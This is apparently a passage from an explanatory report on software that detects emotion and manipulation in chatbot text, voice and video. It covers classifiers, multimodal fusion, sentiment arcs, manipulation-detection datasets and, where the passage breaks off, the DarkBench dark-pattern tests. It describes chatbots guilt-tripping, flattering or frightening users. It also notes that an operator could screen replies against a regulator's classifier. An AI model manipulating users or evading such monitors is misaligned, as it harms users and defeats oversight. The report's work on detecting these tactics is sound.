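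A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, can use the words around "catch" to interpret it. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts them according to the rest of the text, so "catch" gets different numbers in a sentence about a contract than in one about fishing. Developers first train the model to predict missing words in a very large amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labeled texts to predict labels such as "anger" or "joy".

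*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (Sahler and Jentzsch, 2025) used a classifier of this kind, a fine-tuned version of the compact model DistilRoBERTa. Its labelled examples came from three collections: GoEmotions (Reddit comments), MELD (dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*) and ISEAR (people's descriptions of times they felt a certain emotion).

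Such a classifier typically gives each label a raw number, z, and converts these numbers into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of a label = e^z / (the sum of e^z over all labels)

Suppose a classifier with only three labels gives the plea "I need you" a z of 2.0 for sadness, 1.0 for fear and 0.5 for neutral. The values of e^z are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. The probability of sadness is 7.39 / 11.76, or 63 percent, while fear gets 23 percent and neutral 14 percent. These percentages show how the classifier's confidence is split among its labels, not how sad the message is.

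The probabilities must add up to 100 percent even if no label fits, so a classifier with no label for guilt can still give a wrong label a high probability. Developers can partly avoid this problem by having the model give a separate probability for each emotion, so that a message can count as both sad and fearful, or as neither. They still have to decide in advance which emotions to include.

Adding guilt to the labels would not be enough to detect guilt trips. ISEAR includes guilt, but its examples come from people describing their own guilt, such as someone who forgot their mother's birthday. A guilt trip is written by the person trying to cause the guilt, such as a mother who writes "I waited by the phone all day". A classifier trained on confessions may learn to recognise "I'm so sorry" but miss the message that made someone feel they had to apologise. It needs examples of guilt trips,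 labelled with the emotion the writer is trying to make the reader feel.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to recognise sarcasm, if the training set includes sarcastic texts that people labelled correctly. But many classifiers process only one message at a time. "Great, so you're going out again" could be sincere if the user had just recovered from a long illness, and only the earlier conversation would show that.

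### Asking a large language model

A large language model can score a text without being fine-tuned for emotion. The investigator gives it the conversation and an instruction, such as "From 0 to 10, how strongly does the chatbot's last message try to make the user feel guilty about leaving?" The model returns a number, a label or a short explanation. It can do this because it learned from a wide range of text, including novels, arguments and advice columns, and its developers then trained it to follow instructions.

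This makes it easier to ask what emotion a message is likely to cause, as well as what emotion it expresses. The investigator can define guilt in the instruction, add a few examples and give enough context to reveal sarcasm.

A model can label some things in a text much more accurately than others. In Moore and colleagues' study of users with delusions, the model's overall agreement with human coders was almost as high as the coders' agreement with each other, but on one code it was little better than chance. An investigator studying guilt, for example, should therefore check the accuracy of the guilt labels separately.

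A language model's scores can be misleading. VADER's ratings come from a fixed scale, and anyone can repeat the sum by hand, but a language model's "7 out of 10" has no fixed definition. The same message might get a 5 if the investigator rewords the question or the company updates the model. Researchers therefore need to use the same model and instructions when they compare scores from two apps, or from the same app in different years. They also need human labels to decide which score should count as a match.

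Language models can process text in many languages without a new word list for each. But a model that agrees with English speakers about English messages may still misjudge politeness or irony in other languages. A reproach that sounds mild in translation may feel severe to the person who receives it. The model must therefore be checked in each language against native speakers' labels for messages originally written in that language.

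### Which emotion, and towards whom?

The simplest way to classify emotions is with another word list. Mohammad's *Norms of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance for 20,000 English Words* describes one list that links about 14,000 words to eight emotions, and another that gives about 6,000 words intensity scores for anger, fear, joy and sadness. A program can distinguish "I'm terrified" from "I'm furious" by counting how many words in each message are linked to each emotion.

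Neither count shows what the emotion is about. "I'm sad that it's raining" and "I'm sad that you're leaving" express the same emotion, but only the second links it to something the reader is doing. To find a possible guilt trip, software has to identify who feels the emotion and what supposedly caused it. It could then ignore the first sentence and flag the second for a closer look, though the second might still be an honest expression of sadness.

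Targeted or aspect-based sentiment analysis scores sentiment towards a particular person or thing. Companies use it to learn, for example, that diners liked the food but disliked the service, which a single score for the whole review would hide. The same method could help to detect a chatbot that praises the user while insulting their family. VADER gives both "You're great. Your sister is horrible." and "You're horrible. Your sister is great." a score of 0.15. A targeted method would show flattery of the user in the first and an insult to the user in the second.

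Flattery is probably the clearest case for targeted scoring, because it consists of positive statements about the reader. Targeted scoring can distinguish "You have a brilliant mind" from "This is a brilliant film", which overall polarity can't do, but it can't show whether the praise is deserved.

Software usually needs another step to detect an appeal to fear, because a message can threaten the reader without naming a feeling. For example, "Your account closes at midnight" contains no word for fear and expresses no opinion of the reader. The extra step could be to ask a language model whether the sentence warns of a loss and links that loss to a choice.

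### Choosing a chatbot's tone

All of these methods score wording that the chatbot's operator can change. Sahler and Jentzsch tested how precisely a prompt can control the emotion in a model's answers. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, 40 factual questions and 40 that were more open. They asked each question six times, once for each of Ekman's basic emotions. One prompt told the model to answer "expressing disgust" and then asked for the capital of France. They then labelled the 480 answers with the DistilRoBERTa classifier and compared the labels with the emotions they had requested.

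When the researchers requested no emotion, the classifier labelled 55 of the 80 answers neutral and 23 joyful. A one-sentence instruction to express an emotion reached an average F1 of 0.738 across the six emotions. The best prompt, which added six human-written sample answers, one for each emotion, reached 0.785. Random guessing would match the requested emotion about one time in six, so the instruction alone gave the researchers a good deal of control.

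More elaborate prompts often did worse. Asking the model to explain step by step how its answer expressed the emotion reduced the best score to 0.533, partly because the model often gave one-word answers to factual questions. A prompt with sample answers written by another language model scored 0.605. Another six samples, written by a different person, scored only 0.645, so the best prompt's success depended heavily on its particular examples.

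Sahler and Jentzsch also fine-tuned the model on 96 sample answers. It scored 0.743, about the same as with the plain instruction, but its answers became repetitive. Fine-tuning would therefore not help an operator with little data.

These scores depend on the classifier as well as the chatbot. If the chatbot correctly wrote a disgusted answer but the classifier labelled it angry, the chatbot lost credit. It could also gain credit for exaggerated phrases that the classifier recognises easily but a person would find absurd. The researchers chose the best prompt using the same questions they used to calculate its reported score, so 0.785 is probably somewhat higher than the prompt would score on new questions. Newer models are likely to follow such prompts better.

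Emotional instructions had little effect on factual accuracy. With the best prompt, 97.5 percent of factual answers were correct, compared with 100 percent when the researchers requested no emotion. Most of the failures were replies in which the model expressed the emotion by not answering. For example, when asked for the formula for table salt, it wrote that it was sad not to know.

The experiment tested whether operators can add emotion, but not whether they can hide it while keeping its influence on the user. Still, "one more thing" kept people talking without emotional words, and a chatbot's default tone is already mostly neutral or cheerful. An operator who knew that a regulator used a particular classifier could run the same classifier on possible replies and send only those it labels neutral.

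## How is emotion tracked through a video?

An operator can keep the words of a message neutral and still add emotion through tone of voice, a face on the screen or background music. Each of these channels is called a modality, and multimodal analysis scores several together. Most research has used short clips of people giving opinions, but a few researchers have followed emotion through whole films, speeches or adverts. One of them has proposed using the resulting curves of emotion over time to expose persuasion.

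### Measuring words, voice and face

Software transcribes the speech, and a language model represents each word as a list of numbers, as it does with written text. Other programs measure the sound and the picture. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues, 2026) used a program called COVAREP to take 74 measurements of the voice, covering pitch, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another, and the balance of clear tone to noise, which falls when a voice turns hoarse. For faces, it used Facet, which produces 35 numbers for the angle of the head, the position of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and the strength of "action units", which are movements of particular facial muscles.

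A high pitch may come from fear, from excitement or from a speaker whose voice is always high. A model therefore has to learn from labelled clips which combinations of these numbers tend to go with which emotion ratings.

This research relies mainly on two collections of video clips. *MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and Morency, 2016) introduced the first, now called CMU-MOSI. According to *Polarity and Intensity* (2018), it contains 93 YouTube videos by 89 speakers, cut into 2,199 segments that last 4.2 seconds on average. Five paid workers rated each segment from -3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive). *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Bagher Zadeh et al., 2018) introduced the second, CMU-MOSEI, which uses the same scale and has 23,453 clips from more than 1,000 speakers.

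Both collections consist of people giving their opinions on camera. A model that scores well on them can detect whether a speaker likes a film or a product, but nobody labelled the clips for manipulation.

### Three ways to combine them

Suppose a video companion says "Great, so you're going out again" in a flat voice, with a slight frown. VADER scored the words at 0.62, but a voice model might score the sound at -0.7 and a face model might score the picture at -0.6.

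Late fusion makes a separate prediction from each modality, then combines them, often by averaging. Here the average is -0.23, which looks like mild displeasure. The calculation is easy to follow, but the average alone doesn't show that the words and the voice expressed opposite sentiments.

Early fusion combines the measurements before making any prediction. If 300 numbers represent a word, appending 74 for the voice and 35 for the face gives a single list of 409. A model trained on such lists can learn that a cheerful word in a flat voice is usually sarcastic, which an average can't capture. The difficulty is matching the measurements in time. A camera records perhaps 30 frames in the second it takes a speaker to say two or three words, so the software has to decide which frames belong to which word.

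Cross-attention lets the model learn those links instead. *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (2019) built a model around it, so that words, sound and picture need not line up in advance. To link words to sound, the model calculates

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds a list of numbers for each word, K holds one for each moment of sound, and d is the length of those lists. Multiplying Q and K gives a score for how well each word matches each moment, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If "great" scores 2 with one moment of sound and 0 with two others, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model mixes the sound features, V, in those proportions and adds the result to its representation of "great". The flat tone can therefore change how the model interprets the word.

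The stage at which a model combines voice, face and text also matters. Filippakopoulos and colleagues' model refines voice and face separately, each alongside the text, and combines everything only for the final prediction. When they removed these restrictions but kept nearly all the added components, accuracy on CMU-MOSEI fell from 87.8 to 85.5 percent.

### How much do voice and face add?

Wen and Tan (2026), in *Beyond Generative Decoding*, used a simpler method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, which can process text, video frames and sound directly, so they needed no separate programs to measure pitch or eyebrows. Their results are close to those of the more specialised system.

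| Study and dataset | Correct as positive or negative | Correct on seven levels | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filippakopoulos and colleagues, CMU-MOSEI | 87.8% | 56.5% | 0.81 |
| Wen and Tan, CMU-MOSEI | 87.1% | 55.0% | 0.79 |
| Wen and Tan, CMU-MOSI | 89.5% | 52.9% | 0.89 |

Wen and Tan left neutral clips out of the positive-or-negative test, which makes the test easier. Their CMU-MOSI figures also come from the best of four training runs, but the average accuracy over the four was almost as good, at 89.1 percent.

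Most of this success comes from the words. In *Dynamic Interaction-Aware and Causality-Disentangled Framework for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a model that used words, picture and voice classified 86.5 percent of CMU-MOSI clips correctly. It managed 59.4 percent with only the picture and 46.2 percent with only the voice, which is worse than chance. Wen and Tan found that adding video or sound to text could make results worse. Under the same training budget, their model's average error on the seven-point scale was 0.552 with text alone, 0.631 with text and video, and 0.667 with all three. Adding video slightly raised the model's accuracy in telling positive from negative, from 87.3 to 88.1 percent, but adding sound as well lowered it to 85.4 percent.

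In opinion videos, a model that reads the transcript recognizes emotion better than one that sees only the speaker's face. This conflicts with a popular claim, repeated in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (2026), that people convey 55 percent of emotion through the face, 38 percent through the voice and only 7 percent through words.

People do use the voice and the face, however. *Sentiment Analysis on Video Transcripts* (Du, De Langhe and colleagues, 2025) compared labels people gave to a transcript with labels given to the full video. The labels matched for only 63.7 percent of about 1,000 clips from YouTube reviews, and for 69.1 percent of clips from CH-SIMS, a Chinese collection taken mainly from films and television. In one review the words were negative, but a cheerful voice and a smile made the whole clip positive. Two people often disagree about the same clip, so the voice and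 the face may not explain every mismatch.

Du and colleagues also trained a classifier on the transcripts of the YouTube reviews. It reached an F1 of 0.75 against the transcript labels, but only 0.53 against the full-video labels. A detector that uses only transcripts may therefore look accurate when tested against transcript labels and still misjudge what viewers perceive.

How much voice and picture contribute depends heavily on the material. Filippakopoulos and colleagues report that text is about 22 percent more informative than sound or picture on CMU-MOSEI, but that the gap is under 4 percent on CH-SIMS, where professional actors express emotion as fully as they can. *Zero-Shot Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Using LVLMs as a Triage Signal* (2026) tested models on 350 utterances from an Indonesian television series, averaging only five words each. Adding the picture raised one model's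 F1, averaged over positive and negative lines, from 0.72 to 0.95 in the first episode. A second model gained little, and one person had labelled all the lines. Still, it makes sense that a picture helps more when the words convey less. When an animated companion murmurs "Oh, okay" to a departing user, its speech is more like the television dialogue than a film review.

### MultiSentimentArcs

A sentiment arc is the curve made by plotting polarity scores in order. It shows how emotion builds up over two hours, which a score for a single four-second clip can't do. Literary scholars have used such curves for years. In 2021, Jon Chun, a researcher at Kenyon College, created SentimentArcs, a program that draws them for novels and other texts using about three dozen scoring models.

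Chun (2024), in *MultiSentimentArcs*, extended the idea to film. Chun argues that emotionally skilled AI threatens people's autonomy, and that comparing the emotion in different modalities could help expose persuasion, manipulation and deception. Chun used 66 Hollywood films as test material, mostly from the decade after the Second World War, in eight genres including westerns and musicals. Chun chose them because their plots are simple and their emotions easy to follow.

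The program processes the picture in five steps:

1. It splits the film into scenes wherever the image changes by more than a set threshold. Chun adjusted the threshold for each film to get roughly 200 to 400 scenes.
2. It saves one still from the middle of each scene.
3. A small AI model writes a description of the still. Its instructions tell it to act as a film critic who specialises in how faces, lighting, camera angles and colour convey emotion.
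4. VADER, another simple program called TextBlob, and a small language model each give the description a polarity score.
5. A moving average over 10 percent of the film smooths the scores into a curve. The program then rescales the curve so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

The same three scorers rate each subtitle line, which produces a second set of curves for the dialogue. Everything ran on a gaming laptop that cost $1,400. Chun first tried GPT-4o, which did well in early tests, but using it on many thousands of stills would have cost too much.

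Some of these steps remove information that matters for detecting manipulation. In a 100-minute film, a 10 percent window is ten minutes long, so a 30-second appeal to fear makes up a twentieth of the average and may not show up in the arc. Rescaling also removes the overall level of emotion, so a gloomy film and a cheerful one can have identical arcs if their ups and downs come at the same times.

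### Comparing two arcs

Chun measures the agreement between two arcs in three ways. One is ordinary correlation, which is 1 when the arcs rise and fall together in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The other two are based on a distance between the arcs.

Euclidean distance compares the values at each point in time. It squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

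distance = √((a₁ - b₁)² + (a₂ - b₂)² + ... + (aₙ - bₙ)²)

The series (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) each have a single peak, but the second peaks one step later. Their differences are 0, 1, -1 and 0, so the Euclidean distance between them is √2, or about 1.41.

Dynamic time warping allows one series to stretch or wait so that similar values line up. It may match a point in one series with several neighbouring points in the other, as long as it never goes backwards. To find the cheapest alignment, it fills in a table using this rule:

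D(i, j) = cost(aᵢ, bⱼ) + the smallest of D(i-1, j-1), D(i-1, j) and D(i, j-1)

The cost of matching two points is the difference between their values, and D(i, j) is the lowest total cost of aligning the first i points of one series with the first j points of the other. In the example, the opening 0 of the first series can match both opening 0s of the second, the two peaks can match each other, and the last two 0s of the first series can match the final 0 of the second. Each match has a cost of 0, so the distance is 0.

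Dynamic time warping measures whether two curves have the same shape, while Euclidean distance measures whether they have the same values at the same moments. Timing can be crucial in persuasion. A frightening picture just before "call this number now" may push a viewer to act, while the same picture ten minutes earlier may not. Dynamic time warping could treat the two cases as equivalent.

Chun converts both distances into similarities, where 1 means that the curves are identical and 0 that they are completely different.

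### The results for *Royal Wedding*

The most detailed results concern *Royal Wedding*, a 1951 musical with Fred Astaire and Jane Powell.

| Comparison | Euclidean similarity | Time-warping similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER, TextBlob and the language model, scoring descriptions of the stills | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Chun's picture arc and one from Claude 3 Opus | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

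Claude 3 Opus, then a leading commercial model from Anthropic, scored the pictures directly, without a separate description. Chun concludes that the cheap method produces a "very similar" arc. That seems too generous, because a correlation of 0.45 means one curve accounts for only about 20 percent of the variation in the other.

The picture and dialogue arcs agreed poorly on all three measures. Near the beginning, the dialogue became more positive as the characters prepared to take their show to London, while the picture arc fell. Towards the end, the picture arc peaked during a colourful fantasy dance, while the dialogue arc reached a low point. Chun takes these differences as a sign that the picture and the dialogue each capture something the other misses. But the dance has hardly any dialogue to score, and the program draws a smooth curve across gaps between lines, so the low point may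 come from what the characters said before and after the dance.

The three measures are also less independent than they look. Once both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared difference between them equals 2(1 - r), where r is their correlation. A Euclidean similarity calculated from that average is

similarity = 1 - √(2(1 - r)) / 2

This gives 0.83 for a correlation of 0.94 and 0.48 for a correlation of 0.45, almost exactly the values in the table, so the Euclidean figures add almost no information beyond the correlations. The paper prints a sum where this calculation uses an average, but with a sum the similarity would depend on the number of points and could fall below zero.

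### Can an arc expose persuasion?

Chun takes the strong agreement among scoring models as evidence that a coherent emotional curve exists in the film. But for the images, all three models score the same descriptions. If the describing model describes a laugh as a scream, all three will probably agree that the scene is negative. Chun acknowledges that many stills and descriptions are "visibly incorrect" and relies on large numbers and smoothing to cancel the mistakes. That works for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, such as when a model labels every dimly lit scene as sad.

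In the comparison with Claude 3 Opus, the correlation was 0.94 when the scorers shared a description and 0.45 when a different model looked at the pictures. Most of the uncertainty therefore seems to come from deciding what a picture expresses rather than from scoring the words that describe it.

Smoothing can also raise correlations. The increase is partly legitimate, because averaging removes random scoring errors that would hide a real similarity. But neighbouring points on a smoothed curve share most of their scenes, so a curve with 300 points carries roughly as much information as 10 or 15 independent points. Two unrelated series that short would reach a correlation as strong as 0.45, positive or negative, 10–20% of the time. The correlation of 0.94 is far too high for chance. Chun's comparison code also uses time warping to align the curves' timing before calculating their similarity,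 which would make any two curves look more alike.

Even a perfect arc of the emotion in a film would not show what the audience felt, and Chun did not measure viewers' responses. Chu (2017) found in *Audio-Visual Sentiment Analysis for Learning Emotional Arcs in Movies* that certain arcs predicted how many comments short web videos received. Comments are an audience response, but people comment on videos that annoy them as well as on videos that persuade them.

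The biggest gap is that none of the films in the study were labeled as manipulative or not. Without such labels, nobody can calculate precision or a false positive rate, or say what a manipulative arc looks like. *Once More, With Feeling* (2024) scored the emotion in actors' performances across contemporary American films and found that it rises over the running time, so a detector that treated rising emotion as suspicious would flag many ordinary films.

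MultiSentimentArcs is best understood as a tool for finding scenes worth a closer look. To test whether it can detect persuasion, researchers would need videos labelled by people for particular tactics, and measurements of viewers' beliefs before and after watching.

The technical shortcuts are easier to fix. Wen and Tan's model takes up to 16 frames from each short clip, plus the sound, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. MultiSentimentArcs could use such a model instead of relying on one still per scene. Wen and Tan also found a problem with having a model write its score as text, as Chun does. Without further training, their model's average error was 1.44 on the seven-point scale when it wrote a number, and about 2.8 percent of its answers contained no usable number. Adding a small component that calculated the score from the model's internal representation cut the error to 0.67,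 although it had been trained for the task.

### When words, voice and picture disagree

If the words of a video are cheerful and the picture is grim, irony may be the simplest explanation. Someone who says "I love that" with an eye-roll means the opposite and expects the listener to notice. In a drama, the director may want the audience to see fear that a character is trying to hide. Words and tone of voice may also express emotions about different things, as when a doctor describes a serious illness in a reassuring voice.

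A mismatch between voice and words can also be a measurement error. In *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, Dietrich (2026) analysed a speech in the German parliament by the opposition politician Felix Banaszak, who said "Das ist wirklich peinlich" ("That is truly embarrassing"). A model that used only the sound labelled this as happy, with a valence of 0.74. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the transcript as well as the sound, gave it a valence of -0.90. The sound-only model had probably mistaken energy for joy, but a detector that looked for mismatches might have flagged the sentence as deceptive.

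Manipulation can also cause a mismatch. A synthetic salesperson might say "Take all the time you need" in a hurried, anxious voice, so that the transcript looks harmless while the customer feels rushed. But manipulation can also occur when the channels agree, as when a fraudulent charity appeal combines sad words, a trembling voice and a picture of a crying child. Someone who wants to exploit an emotion usually has good reason to express it in every channel. Agreement between channels therefore can't establish whether a video is manipulative, though low agreement is a reason to look at it again.

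*Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) points out that earlier tests often overlooked clips with these conflicts or deliberately left them out. It provides separate sets of clips in which the correct emotion matches the video, the sound or both. *EmoMM* (2026) adds clips with a missing modality to test whether models can identify which evidence to rely on.

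*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a speaker's words and voice conflict. It places both in the same three-dimensional space of valence, arousal and dominance, using Mohammad's word ratings for the text and a trained speech model for the sound. It then converts the distance between them into a probability that they are incongruent. The researchers checked these probabilities against human perception. This method is more useful than comparing two polarity scores, because a calm threat and an angry one differ mainly in arousal. However, the findings may depend on the choice of language model, since on one dataset, replacing the model that read the transcript reversed the apparent relationship between incongruence and the text-only results.

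None of this identifies the cause of a conflict. *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* criticizes earlier benchmarks for the same gap, because they don't test whether a mismatch comes from a speaker hiding an emotion, and it tries to detect hidden emotion. Looking for hidden emotion makes much less sense with an AI presenter than with a person, because the presenter's voice and face are software outputs that need not reflect any feeling. A mismatch there is more likely to come from a design choice or a fault in the animation.

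### Speeches, adverts and generated video

Dietrich's study is also one of the few to draw an arc for a political speech. It divided just under four minutes of Banaszak's speech, which criticised the government's energy policy, into 51 segments. The arc from the sound and the arc from Gemini were only weakly correlated (0.20 for valence and 0.24 for arousal), and neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

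To see which arc was closer to political emotion, Dietrich compared both with ratings from a separate system, in which language models scored segments from -2 (actively divisive) to +2 (unifying). Gemini's valence scores correlated with these ratings at 0.66, and the sound-only scores at 0.10. Gemini's arc stayed negative through most of the speech and turned positive at "Es gibt einen Morgen" ("There is a tomorrow"), the only segment the other system rated as unifying.

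This is weaker support for Gemini than it appears, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the three models that produced the ratings, so Gemini was partly being compared with itself. No human listeners rated the speech. Ten segments, including greetings, had no valid rating, but the reported average is only correct if they were counted as zero. Neutral greetings that score near zero on both scales could raise the correlation. Gemini also did poorly on 535 recordings in which German actors expressed a specified emotion. Its label matched the intended emotion in only 30 percent of them, and never for disgust, although its average stated confidence was 82 percent. Some of the mismatches may be differences in wording, because Gemini could use any label.

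Adverts are a more natural subject than films because their makers openly want to influence the viewer. In *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements*, Ushio, Onishi and Yanagisawa (2026) analysed 1,059 15-second Japanese food adverts. Like Chun, they split each video into scenes and took the middle frame of each scene. AI models then checked the picture and speech for elements such as a logo, a close-up of the product, a catchphrase or a call to action. A statistical model learned which elements usually follow one another, and the researchers calculated how far each scene departed from the model's predictions.

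They call one of the resulting measures "pleasantness" and two others "surprise", because earlier theory links these quantities to those feelings. They found three patterns over the course of an advert, including sustained high emotion and a brief peak followed by decay. Again, no viewers took part, so the pleasantness is a prediction from theory. Unlike a polarity arc, the method can connect a peak to something visible, such as the moment the brand appears. Its stated purpose is to help make adverts more engaging, and two of the paper's three authors work for companies in the advertising group Hakuhodo. Chun warns that people who want to manipulate an audience could use sentiment arcs to plan their stories.

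AI-generated video would make such planning easier. For *EmoVid*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 22,758 clips from cartoons, films and animated stickers, using eight emotions. Fine-tuning the video generator Wan2.1 on these clips raised the share of videos that expressed the emotion requested in a text prompt from 44.2 to 48.3 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. The share with the right polarity (pleasant or unpleasant) rose from 84.2 to 88.3 percent. The generator was already fairly good at polarity before fine-tuning, but even afterwards it missed the exact emotion about half the time.

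Qiu and colleagues also measured how emotions follow one another in real films. A frightening clip was followed by another frightening clip 53 percent of the time, and fear or anger tended to follow sadness. They suggest using these patterns to pace generated videos. An operator who did so could produce a manipulative video with an emotional arc like an ordinary film's.

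## Can software recognise manipulative tactics in a conversation?

A veiled threat such as "I know your manager" contains no emotional words for a sentiment program to score, so researchers have begun to label manipulative tactics as well as tone. People read whole conversations and record whether and how one speaker manipulates another. The researchers then test how well software reproduces those labels.

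### How researchers build a labelled dataset

For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) labelled 4,000 film dialogues, which several later studies build on. They define mental manipulation as language that influences or controls someone's psychological state or perception for the speaker's benefit. This definition is broad because it doesn't require the speaker to bypass or weaken the other person's reasoning. They list 11 techniques, including intimidation, shaming and playing the victim. One of them, "persuasion or seduction", includes using logical reasoning to lower people's defences, which El-Sayed and colleagues might well class as rational persuasion.

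The dialogues came from a public collection of 617 film scripts. Manipulation is rare even in films, so the researchers had to search for likely examples before asking anyone to label them. They matched the scripts against 175 phrases from websites about manipulative people, such as "you are too sensitive". They also had GPT-4 Turbo flag dialogues, but judged only 464 of the 1,378 they checked to be manipulative. They then trained a small classifier on the checked examples to pick the remaining flagged dialogues most likely to be manipulative.

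Seventeen students labelled the dialogues, with three students assigned to each. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was moderate, with a kappa of 0.596. All three agreed on 2,915 dialogues, and the majority decided the other 1,085. Researchers often test detectors only on the unanimous dialogues because those labels are more trustworthy, but this leaves out the dialogues that are hardest to judge. Some labellers also said that long sessions had made them too quick to see manipulation.

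### Mistaking rudeness for manipulation

GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three students considered harmless, a false positive rate of 35 percent. Two smaller models from Meta, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B, did far worse, flagging 879 and 895 of the same dialogues.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the models tended to treat profanity and other rudeness as manipulation. *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, an article from the researchers' university, Dartmouth, describes this as a problem especially for smaller models. Rudeness and manipulation are easy to confuse because some manipulators insult their victims. But a man who shouts "Get out, you idiot!" is openly saying what he wants, while one who sighs "Fine, nobody cares about me anyway" may be using guilt without being rude.

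The evidence for the error rates is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Wang and colleagues don't report separate rates for rude and polite dialogues, and a model that flags 98 percent of harmless dialogues is clearly reacting to more than rudeness. They also softened some of the profanity before labelling, to protect the students, which may have removed some of the best test cases. The harmless dialogues had passed through filters meant to find manipulation, so many of them probably resembled manipulation more than ordinary conversation does.

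Training the models on existing collections of offensive comments didn't solve the problem. After training on one of them, Llama-2-13B still called almost every dialogue manipulative. Training it on MentalManip raised its accuracy from 69.6 to 76.8 percent. GPT-4 Turbo reached 65.7 percent with a plain question and 72.4 percent when the prompt included three labelled examples. Since 68 percent of the test dialogues were manipulative, always answering "yes" would have been more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo was with the plain question.

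Naming the technique was harder still. GPT-4 Turbo found 86 percent of the dialogues with intimidation, but fewer than half of the dialogues it flagged for intimidation contained any. For playing the victim, the technique closest to a guilt trip, only 5.6 percent of its flags were correct. That figure is rough because the test set probably contained only about eight dialogues with this technique.

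### Listing behaviour before judging it

Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, tried to improve detection by changing only the prompt. They first asked the model to list what each person said and did, including non-verbal behaviour such as a sigh, and to note where words and actions conflicted. They then asked it to infer each person's attitude from the list and name any manipulation techniques. The method is named after self-perception theory, which proposes that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour.

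The researchers tested the new method on 220 conversations from *Survivor*, a reality show in which contestants form alliances and vote each other out. Five students judged half of the conversations to be manipulative, but their agreement score was only 0.429. GPT-4o named the techniques with 27 percent accuracy when given a plain prompt, 34 percent when asked to reason step by step, and 42 percent with the new method. On MentalManip, the corresponding figures were 11, 35 and 45 percent.

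The reported gains in F1 are less believable. On the *Survivor* conversations, the new method's reported precision is 0.31, its recall 0.20 and its F1 0.37. F1 can't exceed the midpoint between precision and recall, which is about 0.26 here, even if the scores are averages over several techniques. On MentalManip, the new method had slightly lower precision and recall than step-by-step reasoning, yet its reported F1 is higher. The accuracy figures may be right, but the F1 figures shouldn't count as evidence for the method.

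### Conversations from web videos

Scriptwriters and reality shows both favour drama. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReaMent, a set of 5,000 dialogues from transcripts of unscripted web videos, chosen to be closer to everyday speech. The team started with 102,000 random dialogues, used a language model and the MentalManip phrases to find likely examples of manipulation, and added some dialogues that neither had flagged.

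Three students labelled each dialogue in ReaMent, with an agreement of 0.52. To qualify, students had to match at least 85 percent of the labels on a sample from MentalManip, an earlier dataset. This made the labelling more consistent, but it also means that ReaMent's labels largely reflect how manipulation was understood in MentalManip.

Gao and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to train much smaller ones. The large model created extra training dialogues by recombining pairs with the same label. It also explained the correct label for each dialogue and criticised a deliberately wrong explanation. The criticism was meant to help with harmless dialogues, where ordinary explanations tend to do little more than list things that didn't happen, such as threats or blackmail. The researchers trained the small models first on all this material, then on the explanations and labels,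 and finally on the labels alone.

The researchers tested the results on 671 dialogues whose labels were unanimous.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "manipulative" | 70.3% | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Chat, plain prompt | 70.9% | 72.6% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain prompt | 70.9% | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain prompt | 62.7% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
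| Phi-3.5 Mini, plain prompt | 71.7% | 72.9% | 95.1% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, trained | 81.2% | 89.5% | 83.1% |

GPT-5 Chat was hardly more accurate than a program that labels every dialogue manipulative. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 85 percent of the harmless dialogues, while the trained Phi-3.5 Mini flagged 23 percent. Training also improved the accuracy of two other small models, one from 47.8 to 78.2 percent and the other from 70.6 to 80.0 percent.

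The small models had seen about 2,000 labelled dialogues, from which they could learn what these particular students counted as manipulation. The large models had seen none, so the result doesn't show that a small model understands manipulation better than GPT-5. Including a few labelled examples in the large models' prompts would have made the comparison fairer.

The abstract reports a 14.0 percent gain in accuracy and a 27.3 percent gain in one version of F1 over the strongest competing method. Both gains are relative, and they come from different datasets; the accuracy gain is on courtroom dialogues. On ReaMent, the full method beat the best alternative for each small model by 2.1 to 5.6 percentage points. Gao and colleagues also tested a prompting method called SP, presumably SELF-PERCEPT, on the three small models. Across ReaMent and MentalManip, it beat a plain prompt in three of six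 comparisons and did worse in the other three.

### Provoking dark patterns

In all of these conversations, people were manipulating other people. Testing chatbots adds a difficulty, because researchers also have to decide how to bring out the behaviour they want to measure.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions, using 660 prompts designed to provoke them. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three LLM judges labelled the replies, and three people labelled a sample to check the judges' labels.

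| Pattern | What the chatbot does | Share of replies | Judges' agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
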